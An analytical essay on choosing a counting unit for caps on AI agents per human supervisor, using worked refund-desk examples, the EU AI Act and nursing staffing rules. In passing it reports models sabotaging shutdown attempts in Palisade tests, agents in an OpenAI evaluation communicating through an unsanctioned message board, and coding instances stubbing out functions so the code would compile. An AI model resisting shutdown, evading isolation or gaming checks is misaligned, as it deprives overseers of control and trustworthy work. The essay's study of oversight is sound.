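# Choosing the counting unit for a cap on AI agents per human supervisor

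## What a cap on agents per supervisor limits

A cap on AI agents per supervisor limits how much agent work one person may oversee at the same time. An employer might adopt one as internal policy, or a legislature might write one into law. The cap consists of a number and a counting unit, which is what the number limits. The unit could be the agent, the task in progress, the action per hour, or work weighted by the time it takes to supervise and the harm it could cause. The choice of unit matters more for software than it would for staff, because an operator can split one agent into twenty, or merge twenty into one, by changing a configuration file, and the work produced may be exactly the same. If the unit is poorly chosen, the cap could forbid an operation before such a change and permit it afterwards.

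### Agents, orchestrators and supervisors

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes these steps as a loop in which the system plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. A language model does the planning, and a surrounding program turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. Each action reads or changes something outside the agent. An outward action is one that changes something or reaches a person, such as a payment or an email.

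One design can run many times at once. Each running copy is an instance with its own context, which is the instructions, documents and earlier results that the model works from. Reid and colleagues treat every instance as a separate agent, though what makes one agent rather than several is in dispute. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and starts other agents, called subagents. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of industry representatives about practice as of mid-2026. They report that commercial coding products already use orchestrators and subagents, but that deliberate coordination between agents is rare elsewhere. A merged agent is a single agent that takes over work several agents did before, often handling it as many parallel threads.

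The supervisor is the person responsible for watching, correcting and stopping the agents. Some of that work arrives as escalations, which are cases an agent hands over for a decision, and the supervisor has to look for the rest. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when its operation or output requires it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Someone with the title of supervisor and a stop button may therefore provide no effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

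Time is one of those means, and a cap is meant to protect it so that each supervisor has enough attention to notice a developing harm and stop it. Reid and colleagues explain why more agents use up that attention: the volume of actions and messages grows with the number of agents, the interactions between them become harder to follow, and a failure can spread faster than a person can step in. An overloaded supervisor may keep approving cases at the usual rate but think less about each one, so the shortage does not appear in the output figures.

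Instances of one design also tend to share its faults. Reid and colleagues point out that a single flaw can recur identically across a whole population of agents, which does not happen among employees who think independently. The risks from twenty instances are therefore largely shared rather than separate. This can make supervision easier, since one correction to the shared instructions may repair every instance, but only if the supervisor catches the flaw before the instances have acted on it.

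### Ratios in use

The phrase "human-agent ratio" comes from Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (April 2025), which draws partly on a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries. Microsoft proposed the ratio as a new measure for organisations deciding how many agents a role needs and how many people are needed to guide them. In Microsoft's view, too few agents per person would leave capacity idle, too many would overwhelm people's capacity for judgment and bring business risk and burnout, and the right balance depends on the task.

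Shah (2026), in *Human-Agent Ratio*, observes that this leaves a manager without a figure. Her guide, written for the coding-tools company Augment Code, calculates one from working hours. In her example, a team of eight engineers has 320 working hours a week and sets aside a quarter of them, 80 hours, for oversight. Reviewing colleagues' code takes 40 of those hours, which leaves 40 for agents. Each agent requires 12 hours a week, ten to review its eight changes at an hour and a quarter each and two for administration. The team can therefore sustain three agents, since 40 divided by 12 is a little over three. A maintenance team of six, with a larger allowance for oversight and smaller changes to review, can sustain fourteen. The inputs are illustrative and the publisher sells tools for this purpose, so the results show how to do the calculation but are not evidence of a safe level.

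An actual project reached a much higher ratio. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, to Rust in 11 days. He used about 50 workflows, each a loop in which instances of Claude wrote code, reviewed it and applied corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 instances each, which put about 64 instances under one engineer.

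Even this well-documented case has no single ratio of agents to supervisor. In the phase that repaired compiler errors, the ratio was 4 to 1 counting workflows, 16 to 1 counting loops and 64 to 1 counting instances. Each loop had one instance to write a fix, two to look for faults in it and one to apply the suggestions. In the busiest hour the instances made 695 commits (saved sets of changes), about one every five seconds, which was too fast for anyone to read them as they arrived.

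For most of the 11 days, Sumner read samples of the output and, when something went wrong, had Claude change the loop that had produced the error. About two minutes into the first full run, instances sharing one copy of the code began to run commands that interfered with one another's work, so he had the workflow's instructions rewritten to forbid those commands. Later, instances that had been told to make the code compile replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, and a new rule for the reviewing instances stopped this within a few hours. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which redesigns the system or the task. Sumner's work was largely systemic, and the time it took depended more on how many kinds of error appeared than on how many instances were running.

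The figure of 64 may not apply to other work. Sumner is an Anthropic employee describing his own project, and he used a model that the company had not yet released. Bun also had an automatic test suite of more than a million checks, and the new code went into the main version only after passing all of them. Reid and colleagues call software engineering something of an exception because a program can verify the output and errors surface quickly. The project still introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did, which the team has since fixed. An agent that pays out money or writes to customers has no comparable tests to pass before its actions take effect.

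### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to arrange human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but the two articles that set out this duty give no number of agents or systems per person. The European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text as at 27 July 2026) requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

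A supervisor with all those abilities could have time to use them for one agent but not for two hundred. The text gives no number of agents beyond which oversight stops being effective. An authority might still conclude that one person had too many agents, but it would have to argue each case from the general standard.

Article 14 requires a specific number of people only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the organisation acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This sets a minimum number of people per decision but does not limit how many identifications the same two people may confirm in a day.

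Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system in operation and keep any automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. The article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures specified by the provider. "Support" could reasonably include enough time for the job, but the deployer still decides how many agents to give each person. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, and that this focus does not adequately deal with design and context as causes of the bias. A supervisor's workload is surely part of the context.

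None of these duties is binding yet. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release carried by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The rules for stand-alone systems had been due to start in August 2026. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

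Many agents will remain outside these rules even then. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The high-risk class covers certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems intended for use in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that handles refunds for a shop would probably not qualify. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the oversight provisions suit agents poorly because agents are meant to operate largely without people.

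### Two kinds of healthcare ratio

Healthcare staffing rules limit two different things. A nurse staffing ratio limits how many patients each nurse cares for. A pharmacy ratio can instead limit how many workers each supervisor has, by capping the number of technicians per pharmacist. The technicians fill the prescriptions, and the pharmacist is responsible for what they fill.

A cap on agents is more like a limit on technicians per pharmacist than a limit on patients per nurse, because agents do work for which someone else is answerable. When a nurse has too many patients, some care is late or missed, and patients and colleagues may notice. But a pharmacist with too many technicians can rush the checks on their work while prescriptions still go out on time. The supervisor's load also depends on how good the workers are. A careful technician takes up less of a pharmacist's time than a careless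 one, but a simple ratio counts them the same.

The comparison is limited for both kinds of rule because patients and technicians are people, whom an inspector can count. A hospital cannot combine twenty patients into one to satisfy a staffing rule, and a pharmacy cannot merge its technicians. Agents have no such natural boundary, so a rule about them has to define what counts as one agent.

### Five tests of a counting unit

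A unit should first of all rise and fall with the supervisor's load, since the cap is meant to protect the supervisor's attention. Shah's two engineering teams show how easily a count of agents can fail to do this. Each week, an agent on her maintenance team submits 20 small changes and takes seven hours to supervise, including administration, while an agent on the product team submits eight larger changes and takes 12 hours. Counting agents treats the two as equal loads, and counting changes wrongly makes the maintenance agent the heavier one.

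Possible harm needs a separate test because it can change while the supervisor's workload stays the same. Checking a £5 refund may take as long as checking a £5,000 one, but a mistake on the larger refund could do far more harm. Article 14 ties oversight measures to risk. If the counting unit ignored risk, the possible harm under one supervisor could grow a thousandfold without bringing the supervisor any closer to the cap.

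An inspector must also be able to verify the count from records. Logs can show how many payments an agent made if they cover the right events, but even a precisely defined unit is of little use if the logs were deleted before the inspection. Logs are less reliable evidence of how difficult a case was or how closely a supervisor read it. A unit that relies on the employer's own estimates encourages the employer to estimate in its own favor.

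Another test is whether the count stays the same when somebody reorganises identical work. If it changes, an operator can comply by relabelling. Sumner's project could have been over a cap of 20 when counted in instances and under it when counted in loops, while producing the same code at the same speed. The test applies only where the work is identical, including the agents' permissions and how errors can spread between them, because the count should change when a new arrangement creates a new hazard.

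Finally, the unit should not penalise safer practice. Half of the 64 instances in the compiler-error phase of the Bun port only looked for faults in the work of others. Under a cap on instances, the easiest way to comply would have been to remove these reviewers, which would have cut the count to 32 but left one person with less protection against bad code. Similarly, if every escalation used up part of an allowance, an employer could stay within the cap by setting its agents to ask for help less often.

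These tests can conflict. Minutes of attention are a close measure of the supervisor's load but are harder to verify than a number of payments. The tests also rest on the assumption that a count is worth having, which is open to challenge. Reid and colleagues, for instance, want oversight to shift towards operational guardrails and controls that work at the speed of the agents.

### The refund desk

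An invented example lets us compare units on the same work. A shop uses AI agents to decide refund claims, and one person supervises them through an eight-hour shift. The agents handle 600 claims, each taking 16 minutes and 12 actions: ten lookups, one message to the customer and one payment. The supervisor has 420 of the shift's 480 minutes available for supervision.

| Quantity | Amount per shift | How it arises |
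|---|---|---|
| Claims | 600 | 75 an hour for 8 hours |
| Agent working time | 9,600 minutes | 600 claims × 16 minutes |
| Claims in progress, on average | 20 | 9,600 minutes ÷ 480 minutes |
| Actions | 7,200 | 600 claims × 12, or 900 an hour |
| Outward actions | 1,200 | 600 messages and 600 payments |
| Time on escalations | 180 minutes | 30 escalations × 6 minutes |
| Time on spot checks | 114 minutes | 57 checks × 2 minutes |
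| Total supervision time | 294 minutes | 180 + 114 |
| Utilisation | 70% | 294 minutes ÷ 420 minutes |

Utilisation is the share of the supervisor's available time spent on supervision. Here 126 minutes remain free, and how much of that time a supervisor needs for busy spells is a separate question. The agents escalate one claim in twenty, and the supervisor spot-checks one in ten of the rest. The other 513 claims, more than 85% of the total, go through without a person looking at them.

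Four arrangements can do this work:

- A: 20 separate agents each take one claim at a time.
- B: An orchestrator hands out the claims to 20 subagents.
- C: One merged agent runs 20 parallel threads.
- D: The 20 agents of arrangement A remain, and a checking agent settles 20 of the 30 escalations before they reach the supervisor.

The example assumes that A, B and C produce the same decisions and payments and require the same 294 minutes of supervision. Yet A counts as 20 agents and C as 1. B counts as 1 if only the orchestrator is counted, or as 21 under a whole-tree count, which includes every subagent at every level.

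Arrangement D has 21 agents and takes less of the supervisor's time. Ten escalations at six minutes each and the same 57 spot checks take 174 minutes, a utilisation of 41%. The shop could use the 120 minutes saved to examine the checking agent's decisions or to put more claims through the desk under the same supervisor. But 20 claims that the original agents judged too doubtful to settle no longer reach a person. The checking agent decides them instead, and utilisation falls by the same amount whether it decides them well or badly.

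## Counting agents and deciding where one ends

An inspector at the refund desk could not apply a cap of 20 agents per supervisor without deciding where one agent ends and the next begins. There are at least five places to draw that boundary, and they give different totals for the same 600 claims.

### Five candidates for one agent

The widest possible unit is the model, the trained system that a developer releases and many customers run at once. If every refund agent runs on the same model, the desk has one agent, even if the shop handles 600,000 claims a shift. Reid and colleagues use a narrower unit, the instance. By that measure, arrangement A has 20 agents and arrangement B has 21. Arrangement C, with its 20 parallel threads, is harder to count. It is one instance if the threads share a context and 20 if each has its own, and an inspector might have to read the shop's code to find out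 which.

Counting conversation threads avoids that difficulty. A thread is one continuous exchange between a model and the people or tools it works with, and C has 20 of them whether or not they share a context. But the amount of work per thread isn't fixed. If the agents spend half their time waiting for databases to respond, the shop could have each thread alternate between two claims, and 10 threads would do the work of 20.

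An inspector could instead count holders of credentials, the logins, keys and permissions that let software act on other systems. The payment service keeps its own record of these credentials, but 20 agents may share one login. The last option is to count each group of instances that share a goal, which might make the whole refund desk one agent. The table assumes that every instance runs on the same model.

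| What counts as one agent | A: separate agents | B: orchestrator and subagents | C: merged agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Instance | 20 | 21 | 1 or 20 |
| Conversation thread | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| Holder of credentials | 1 to 20 | 1 to 21 | 1 to 20 |
| Group sharing a goal | 1 to 20 | 1 to 21 | 1 to 20 |

If a rule capped "agents" without defining the term, operators would probably count according to their own usage. For B, an operator might even leave out the orchestrator, which handles no claims, and report 20 agents.

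*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) describes two web-browsing systems, one made of three agents and the other of a single agent. In the first, one agent may only search, one may only open pages, and one may only find text within a page. All three read the same conversation and bid for control of it. The single agent was trained from the same base model to use all three tools. An inspector would count three agents in the first system if counting trained models or permissions, one if counting conversations, and arguably one if counting goals, since all three are trying to answer the same question.

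### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, treat the boundary as a legal problem, because when an AI agent causes harm, a court has to establish which agent did it. In their hypothetical case, set in 2030, a person lets Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on a rival company's model and sends out a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that authorised one of the connections.

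Arbel and colleagues ask whether the copies of Claude are one agent, because they started out identical, or 18, because each has its own task and memory. Elsewhere they give the choice as one or 17, which leaves out the parent. The count for Arrangement B is likewise 20 or 21, depending on whether it includes the parent.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each action of an AI system to a human principal, the person or company behind it. They compare it to know-your-customer rules, which require banks to identify who is making a transaction. Thick identity distinguishes agents by their goals. They think the law will need thick identity because people cannot foresee or monitor everything their agents do, so courts will sometimes have to penalise an agent directly, for example by taking assets it needs. Such a penalty deters only if it falls on the entity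 pursuing the goal.

In one example, Anna gets the blame whenever she or her identical twin, Betty, misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's offences, and the law can deter them only by treating them as one agent and punishing both. There are two bodies in each case, but the right count depends on how the twins' goals are connected.

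Arbel and colleagues list six difficulties in counting AI agents this way. In a swarm of copies, it is hard to tell which ones share a coherent set of beliefs and desires. Agents built on different companies' models can cooperate closely, so knowing which company made the model does not settle where one agent ends. When an agent is copied, it is unclear which copy, if any, continues the original, and an operator may copy only the model, or its instructions as well, or the entire conversation so far. An agent can also change piece by piece as its developer updates the model and its operator rewrites the instructions, which makes it unclear whether it is still the same agent. Instances may last for one short job or for years, so it is hard to write a general rule about lifetimes. Finally, nobody can yet read an agent's goals from the billions of numbers that make up a model, and behaviour can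 mislead because two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals.

Experiments offer only indirect evidence about where an agent's goals end. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt said that no other copy of them would ever run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend their concern to their copies. The inference may be right, but it depends on how models react to a prompt's wording, so an inspector could not base a headcount on it.

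### Which identity a cap needs

A cap needs thin identity because the limit applies to a person. If nobody can connect an agent's payments with a particular supervisor, a shop can assign its surplus agents to a manager who never looks at them. The connection also has to be more specific than the one Arbel and colleagues describe, because the human principal for liability may be the shop's owner, while the cap concerns the employee who watches the agents.

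Thin identity does not give a count of agents, however. In arrangements A, B and C, every payment traces back to the same supervisor, and it would do so whether there were one agent or 2,000. An inspector would so know whose limit applied, but not how close that person was to reaching it.

Thick identity would give a count, but one designed for deterrence. Suppose each of the 20 refund agents doesn't care which of them settles a claim, as long as one of them does. They then resemble the twins who share their interests, and on Arbel and colleagues' reasoning they are one agent. If each agent cared only about its own claims, the desk would have 20 agents. Either way, the supervisor would have the same 87 cases to look at, made up of 30 escalations to decide and 57 other claims to check.

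Shared goals do matter to supervision, because instances that have them may cooperate to get past a control, and a supervisor should know about that danger. But an employer can't work out from a shared goal how many minutes it takes to supervise the group. A cap therefore needs thin identity to identify the responsible supervisor, and also some measure of the work, which neither kind of identity provides.

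Arbel and colleagues' own solution also leaves the number of agents unknown. They propose the A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and a managing agent could delegate limited use of it to any number of subordinates. Because the company's assets are useful for almost any goal, they expect managing agents to share real power only with agents whose goals match their own. Badly organised companies would run out of money, and the survivors would each behave like one coherent agent. A victim could then sue the company without knowing how many agents it contained. An inspector enforcing a cap on agents per supervisor, however, would need to find out that number.

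### The argument for a headcount

A reasonable argument for a plain headcount rests on two premises. The first is that each agent needs a similar amount of attention, and the second is that the number of agents cannot change unless the total attention they need also changes. If both hold, limiting the number of agents limits the attention they need. A headcount is also easy to enforce, because the software that starts agents can block new ones once the cap is reached.

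In arrangement A, the premise that agents need similar attention looks reasonable. The supervisor spends 294 minutes of a shift on 20 agents, or 14.7 minutes per agent. Differences between agents average out as long as the mix of claims stays the same. A regulator who had studied only this arrangement could set the cap at 28 agents, which would take about 412 of the supervisor's 420 available minutes.

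The same cap would fail in arrangement C, where a single merged agent requires all 294 minutes. A supervisor with 28 merged agents would need 8,232 minutes, almost 20 times the 420 available in a shift. A regulator who had started from C would have set the cap at one. A shop that kept its agents separate could then give each supervisor only one agent, which would take less than 15 minutes of the supervisor's time per shift. In arrangement B, a cap of 28 permits 27 subagents if every agent counts, or 28 orchestrators with 560 subagents if only orchestrators count.

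The same example contradicts the premise that the number cannot change on its own, because the count ranges from 1 to 21 for identical work. A defender of the headcount could object that reorganising agents may have drawbacks the example leaves out. If merging agents made them slower or less accurate, operators might not do it just to satisfy a rule.

Merging agents into one does reduce performance on some kinds of work. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tested its K2.5 model both as a single agent and as an orchestrator with a swarm of subagents. In the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the single agent scored 60.6% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research, and the swarm scored 78.4%. On WideSearch, which requires broad searches across many sources, the scores were 72.7% and 79.0%, and the swarm reached a given score three to four and a half times faster. The largest proportional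 gain, from 41.6% to 58.3%, was on the company's own benchmark, whose tasks were designed to reward dividing the work.

These figures come from Moonshot, the developer, and compare a swarm with an agent that works one step at a time. The merged agent at the refund desk runs 20 threads at once, so it would keep most of the speed. Refund claims are also largely unrelated to one another, unlike the parts of a research question. An operator who merged the refund agents would probably lose much less than the figures suggest, and the cap would give that operator a reason to merge them.

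### How orchestrators set the number

The operator may not know in advance how many agents a job will use. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models manage other agents, defines an agent swarm as a system in which one orchestrator creates subagents during the work, rather than starting with a fixed set, and gives each a role, a model and tools. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes starting a subagent as one of the actions the orchestrator can take in such systems.

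The number of subagents an orchestrator starts can depend on its training as well as on the task. Moonshot trained K2.5's orchestrator to decide whether, when and how to divide its work, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The developers added a reward for starting subagents to keep the orchestrator from falling back on doing everything as a single agent, which they call serial collapse. That created an incentive to start many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully, which they call spurious parallelism, so they also rewarded the completion of subtasks. They reduced both extra rewards to zero over the course of training, leaving only the reward for the quality of the result.

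Moonshot also limited the orchestrator's time by a measure called critical steps. At each stage of a job, the measure adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent, and the stages are then summed:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose an orchestrator takes one step to start ten subagents, and each subagent then takes eight steps. The stage counts as nine critical steps, although the system has taken 81 in total. If the orchestrator instead splits the same 80 steps among 20 subagents, the count falls to five. Using more subagents therefore gives a better result on this measure whenever it shortens the longest branch. The measure doesn't include the time a person would need to check the subagents' work.

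In other systems, a written instruction influences the number of agents. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation to subagents, includes example instructions for an orchestrator. They assign three parallel agents to three independent monthly summaries, one agent to a read-only comparison, and a swarm working from one template to a uniform check of five web pages. An operator could reduce the count in the first example from three to one by rewriting it so that one agent produces the summaries in turn. A prompt in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lets the model use as many subagents as it finds helpful, from none up to the 15 that the computer can run at once.

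Commercial swarms can be far larger. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement, K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents over as many as 1,500 coordinated steps. According to the company's *Agent Swarm*, its successor K2.6, released in April 2026, raised the limits to 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls per task, and the service now runs on the company's K3 model. In one of the company's examples, a request to find the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches produced 300 subagents. If one person made that request, a single message put 300 agents under their supervision.

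These figures are the vendor's maximums and do not show how many subagents a typical request creates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* rates the evidence for the K2.5 figures as high, because they appear in a technical report, and the evidence for the K2.6 figures as medium-high, because they come from a company blog and product material. The figures also suggest how small a subagent's job can be. If a task reached both limits, each subagent would average 15 steps under K2.5 and about 13 under K2.6. One refund claim takes 12 actions, so a subagent in one of these swarms may do about as much as a refund agent does on a single claim. A refund agent in arrangement A, by contrast, handles 30 claims in a shift.

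An even larger number comes from a test at OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in July 2026 involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments and intended to keep them isolated from one another. But roughly 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files within about five days.

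A headcount would not have changed when those agents made contact, although interacting agents are harder to follow than isolated ones. If the unit had been a group with a common goal, the count might even have fallen as supervision became harder. The episode shows that agents can change how they are connected without the operator deciding that they should. Because it happened in an OpenAI evaluation, the number of agents involved is weak evidence of how many a company would put under one employee.

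Subagents also differ in how long they last. Some agents exist for only a few seconds, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, while others persist across many jobs. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, a subagent that finishes a task returns to a pool and keeps the record of its work. The surrounding software then gives it new instructions and tools and assigns it to review work. An inspector who counted roles could therefore count the same process twice, once as a browsing agent and once as a reviewer.

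### Counting the whole tree

The natural fix for arrangement B is to count the whole tree, including subagents. An operator could then no longer present 20 workers as one agent. Moonshot's YouTube example would count as 301 agents, including the orchestrator.

The repair doesn't address arrangement C. Under a cap of 20, the shop could run A but not B, which has 21 agents. It could also run C, with either 20 threads or 200. The easiest way to bring B within the cap would be to merge some of its subagents.

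Merging subagents into one agent would often make the work harder to inspect. With separate subagents, a shop can deny payment access to the one that reads customers' messages, keep a log for each, and stop one while the others continue. A merged agent needs all the permissions, and its log may mix many claims. Under a whole-tree count, reviewers also count toward the supervisor's cap, including the fresh subagents that the prompt in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* requires to check results independently.

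Splitting work does not guarantee that anyone can inspect the parts, though. K2.5's subagents return only the relevant outputs to the orchestrator, not the full record of their steps. This keeps the orchestrator's context from filling up, but a supervisor who read only the orchestrator's record could learn less than from a single agent's complete log. The shop benefits from separate subagents only if it keeps their logs and has somebody look at them. A whole-tree count treats each subagent as one, whether it has a complete log or none.

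It is also unclear where a tree of agents ends. In the invented case of the home network, Claude started seventeen copies of itself but only consulted the rival company's service. If the agents behind that service do not count, an operator can shrink its tree by buying outside work instead of starting subagents. If they do count, a supervisor may exceed the cap because of agents that another company started without telling anyone. This may soon matter in practice. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* reports that K2.6 came with Claw Groups, a research preview of coordination between agents from different vendors.

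A stricter rule could count threads as well as subagents. Arrangement C would then count as 20, in line with A and close to B. The shop could respond by giving each thread several claims, and the regulator would have to add a limit on claims per thread. The number of claims would then limit the shop, and the number of agents would hardly matter.

### Registering agents and counting credentials

A regulator might instead require every agent to have an identifier registered with its supervisor's name. This would help with thin identity, but the register would contain whatever the operator declared. The shop would truthfully register 20 agents for arrangement A and one for arrangement C.

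Arbel, Goldstein and Salib find a similar weakness in a bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress in May 2026. The bill would require a company run entirely by AI agents to declare this in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the three writers call the requirement "A label, not a leash" because the bill does not provide for registries, digital keys or disclosure of the owners. Those additions would help a victim find the responsible company. A digital key could also prove that an action came from a registered agent, but none of the additions would prove that only one instance was using the key.

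One advantage of counting keys or other credentials is that an outside body often issues them. A payment service records how many logins it has given the shop, and the shop cannot alter that record. But the shop can have all its agents share one login. Even a ban on simultaneous use might not prevent this, because the desk makes only 600 payments in eight hours, and the agents could take turns making them through one login, at an average of one every 48 seconds.

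An operator can also broaden an existing credential, for instance by raising the refund limit on an agent's login, and the count would stay at one. Counting credentials also discourages the safer practice of giving each agent only the permissions it needs. In the browsing system from *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, three agents with one tool each would count as three, while a single agent with all three tools would count as one.

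### Peak and average counts

Short-lived subagents are also hard to count because their number depends on when the inspector looks. Suppose the refund desk's orchestrator starts a new subagent for each claim and ends it when the claim is settled, and each hour's 75 claims arrive together on the hour. Then 75 subagents work for 16 minutes, and none work for the rest of the hour. The peak is 75, the average is 20 (75 × 16 ÷ 60), and the number created in the shift is 600. All three figures describe the same workload as arrangement A, in which 20 agents work steadily.

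The peak count has some effect on whether the supervisor can keep up. An average hour brings 3.75 escalations, which take the supervisor 22.5 minutes to decide. If they all arrive within the 16 minutes when the subagents are working, some customers have to wait. Such surges do not show in an average count. An operator could run 300 subagents for 32 minutes, have none for the rest of the shift and still report an average of 20.

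But a limit on the peak can be too strict where a short delay does no harm. With a peak limit of 20 subagents, the last 15 claims in the first hourly batch would wait 48 minutes to begin. The shop could avoid most of this wait by starting all 75 at once and queuing their escalations for the supervisor to take one at a time. The supervisor would then have a steady flow of decisions even with a peak count of 75. The demand on the supervisor's attention depends on the timing of the escalations, and the timing of the agents is only a rough guide to that.

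Averages also depend on whether the software keeps subagents running after they finish a task. On a quiet day with half as many claims, an orchestrator that ended each subagent after its claim would have an average of ten. A pool of 20 permanent subagents would still have an average of 20, although half would be idle at any moment. An inspector could exclude idle agents, but would then have to decide whether an agent waiting for a customer's reply is idle. The system in *ArcticSwarm* turns unoccupied subagents into reviewers, so its average would stay high because of checks that make the work safer.

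A limit on the number of agents working at one time does not limit the number created. The prompt in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* allows 15 active subagents, calls for new ones to carry out reviews, and has the work continue until the user interrupts it or it reaches its usage limits. Over several days, such a run could create hundreds of subagents without exceeding 15 at once. *ArcticSwarm* instead limits the total number of subagents created in a run. This total is easier to check because it requires only a list of subagents, not their start and finish times. However, it is a worse guide to workload because it counts a subagent that lasted ten seconds the same as one that worked all day.

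A headcount is most defensible when the design is fixed in advance. An employer who uses only arrangement A, stops the agents from starting others and measures how long supervision takes can reasonably set the cap at 28 and have the software enforce it. The employer would have to measure again after changing the design. A legislature cannot rely on the design staying fixed, because operators can choose their designs after reading the law.

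## Nursing ratios that count unlike workers as equal

Even if everyone agreed on where one agent ends and another begins, a headcount would still treat all agents alike. American nursing homes have long faced this problem. Nobody disputes what counts as one nurse, but several states wrote staffing rules that counted an hour from the most qualified nurse the same as an hour from an aide. Researchers have since measured how the homes responded.

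### Hours per resident day

Most of these rules set a minimum number of nursing hours per resident day, the hours nursing staff work in a day divided by the number of residents. At a minimum of 3.2, a home with 100 residents needs 320 hours a day, or 40 eight-hour shifts. Some states instead set a ratio of staff to residents, which can be converted into hours. Maine's ratio was one worker to five residents by day, 10 in the evening and 15 at night. *The Effects of State Minimum Staffing Standards on Staffing, Quality of Care* (Park, 2007) gives the equivalent as 2.93 hours per resident day (8/5 + 8/10 + 8/15).

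Unlike a ratio for each shift, a daily total of staff hours lets the home decide when its staff work. In a 2017 review of state rules, the Center for Medicare Advocacy reports that the industry usually prefers hours because they are flexible, and that residents' advocates prefer ratios because they are easier to monitor. Where states set ratios by shift, some homes moved staff from days to nights and weekends.

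The three grades of nursing staff, from most to least trained, are registered nurses, licensed practical nurses and aides. Aides help residents wash, eat and use the toilet, and are often the first to notice that someone is getting worse. PHI (2026), which campaigns for care workers, puts aides' median wage at $18.83 an hour.

Suppose a registered nurse costs twice as much per hour as an aide, and the state raises the minimum from 3.0 hours to 3.2. A home with 100 residents then needs another 20 hours a day, which would cost about $377 from aides or $753 from registered nurses. The home could also comply without spending more by cutting 20 hours of registered nursing and adding 40 hours of aides, which would raise its total by the required 20 hours.

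Until 2000, California had a crude protection against this: it counted the hours of registered and practical nurses double. A practical nurse who cost one and a half times as much as an aide was therefore the cheaper way to meet the minimum. The state then raised the minimum from 3.0 to 3.2 hours and ended the double counting. Ohio raised its minimum from 1.6 to 2.75 hours in 2002 and also counted all grades of staff equally.

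### How homes met the minimum

In *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, Chen and Grabowski (2014) used the changes in California and Ohio to test what a uniform count does. According to the trade publication McKnight's, they analyzed more than 45,000 yearly observations of nursing homes from 1996 to 2006, including homes in states without a minimum. Total nursing hours per resident rose by 5% on average, but hours from registered nurses fell while hours from practical nurses and aides rose. The standards therefore lowered the skill mix, the proportion of more qualified staff among the staff counted.

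The 5% increase is small compared with Ohio's 72% increase in the minimum, probably because most homes already had more staff than the new rule required. Ohio set aside $13 million to help homes comply, but only 19 applied and the state spent $1 million. The quarter of homes with the fewest staff added hours in all three grades, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy's account of the study. The best-staffed quarter kept its nurses and cut aides. The overall fall in registered nursing therefore seems to have come from homes in the middle, which were close enough to the minimum for a swap between grades to matter.

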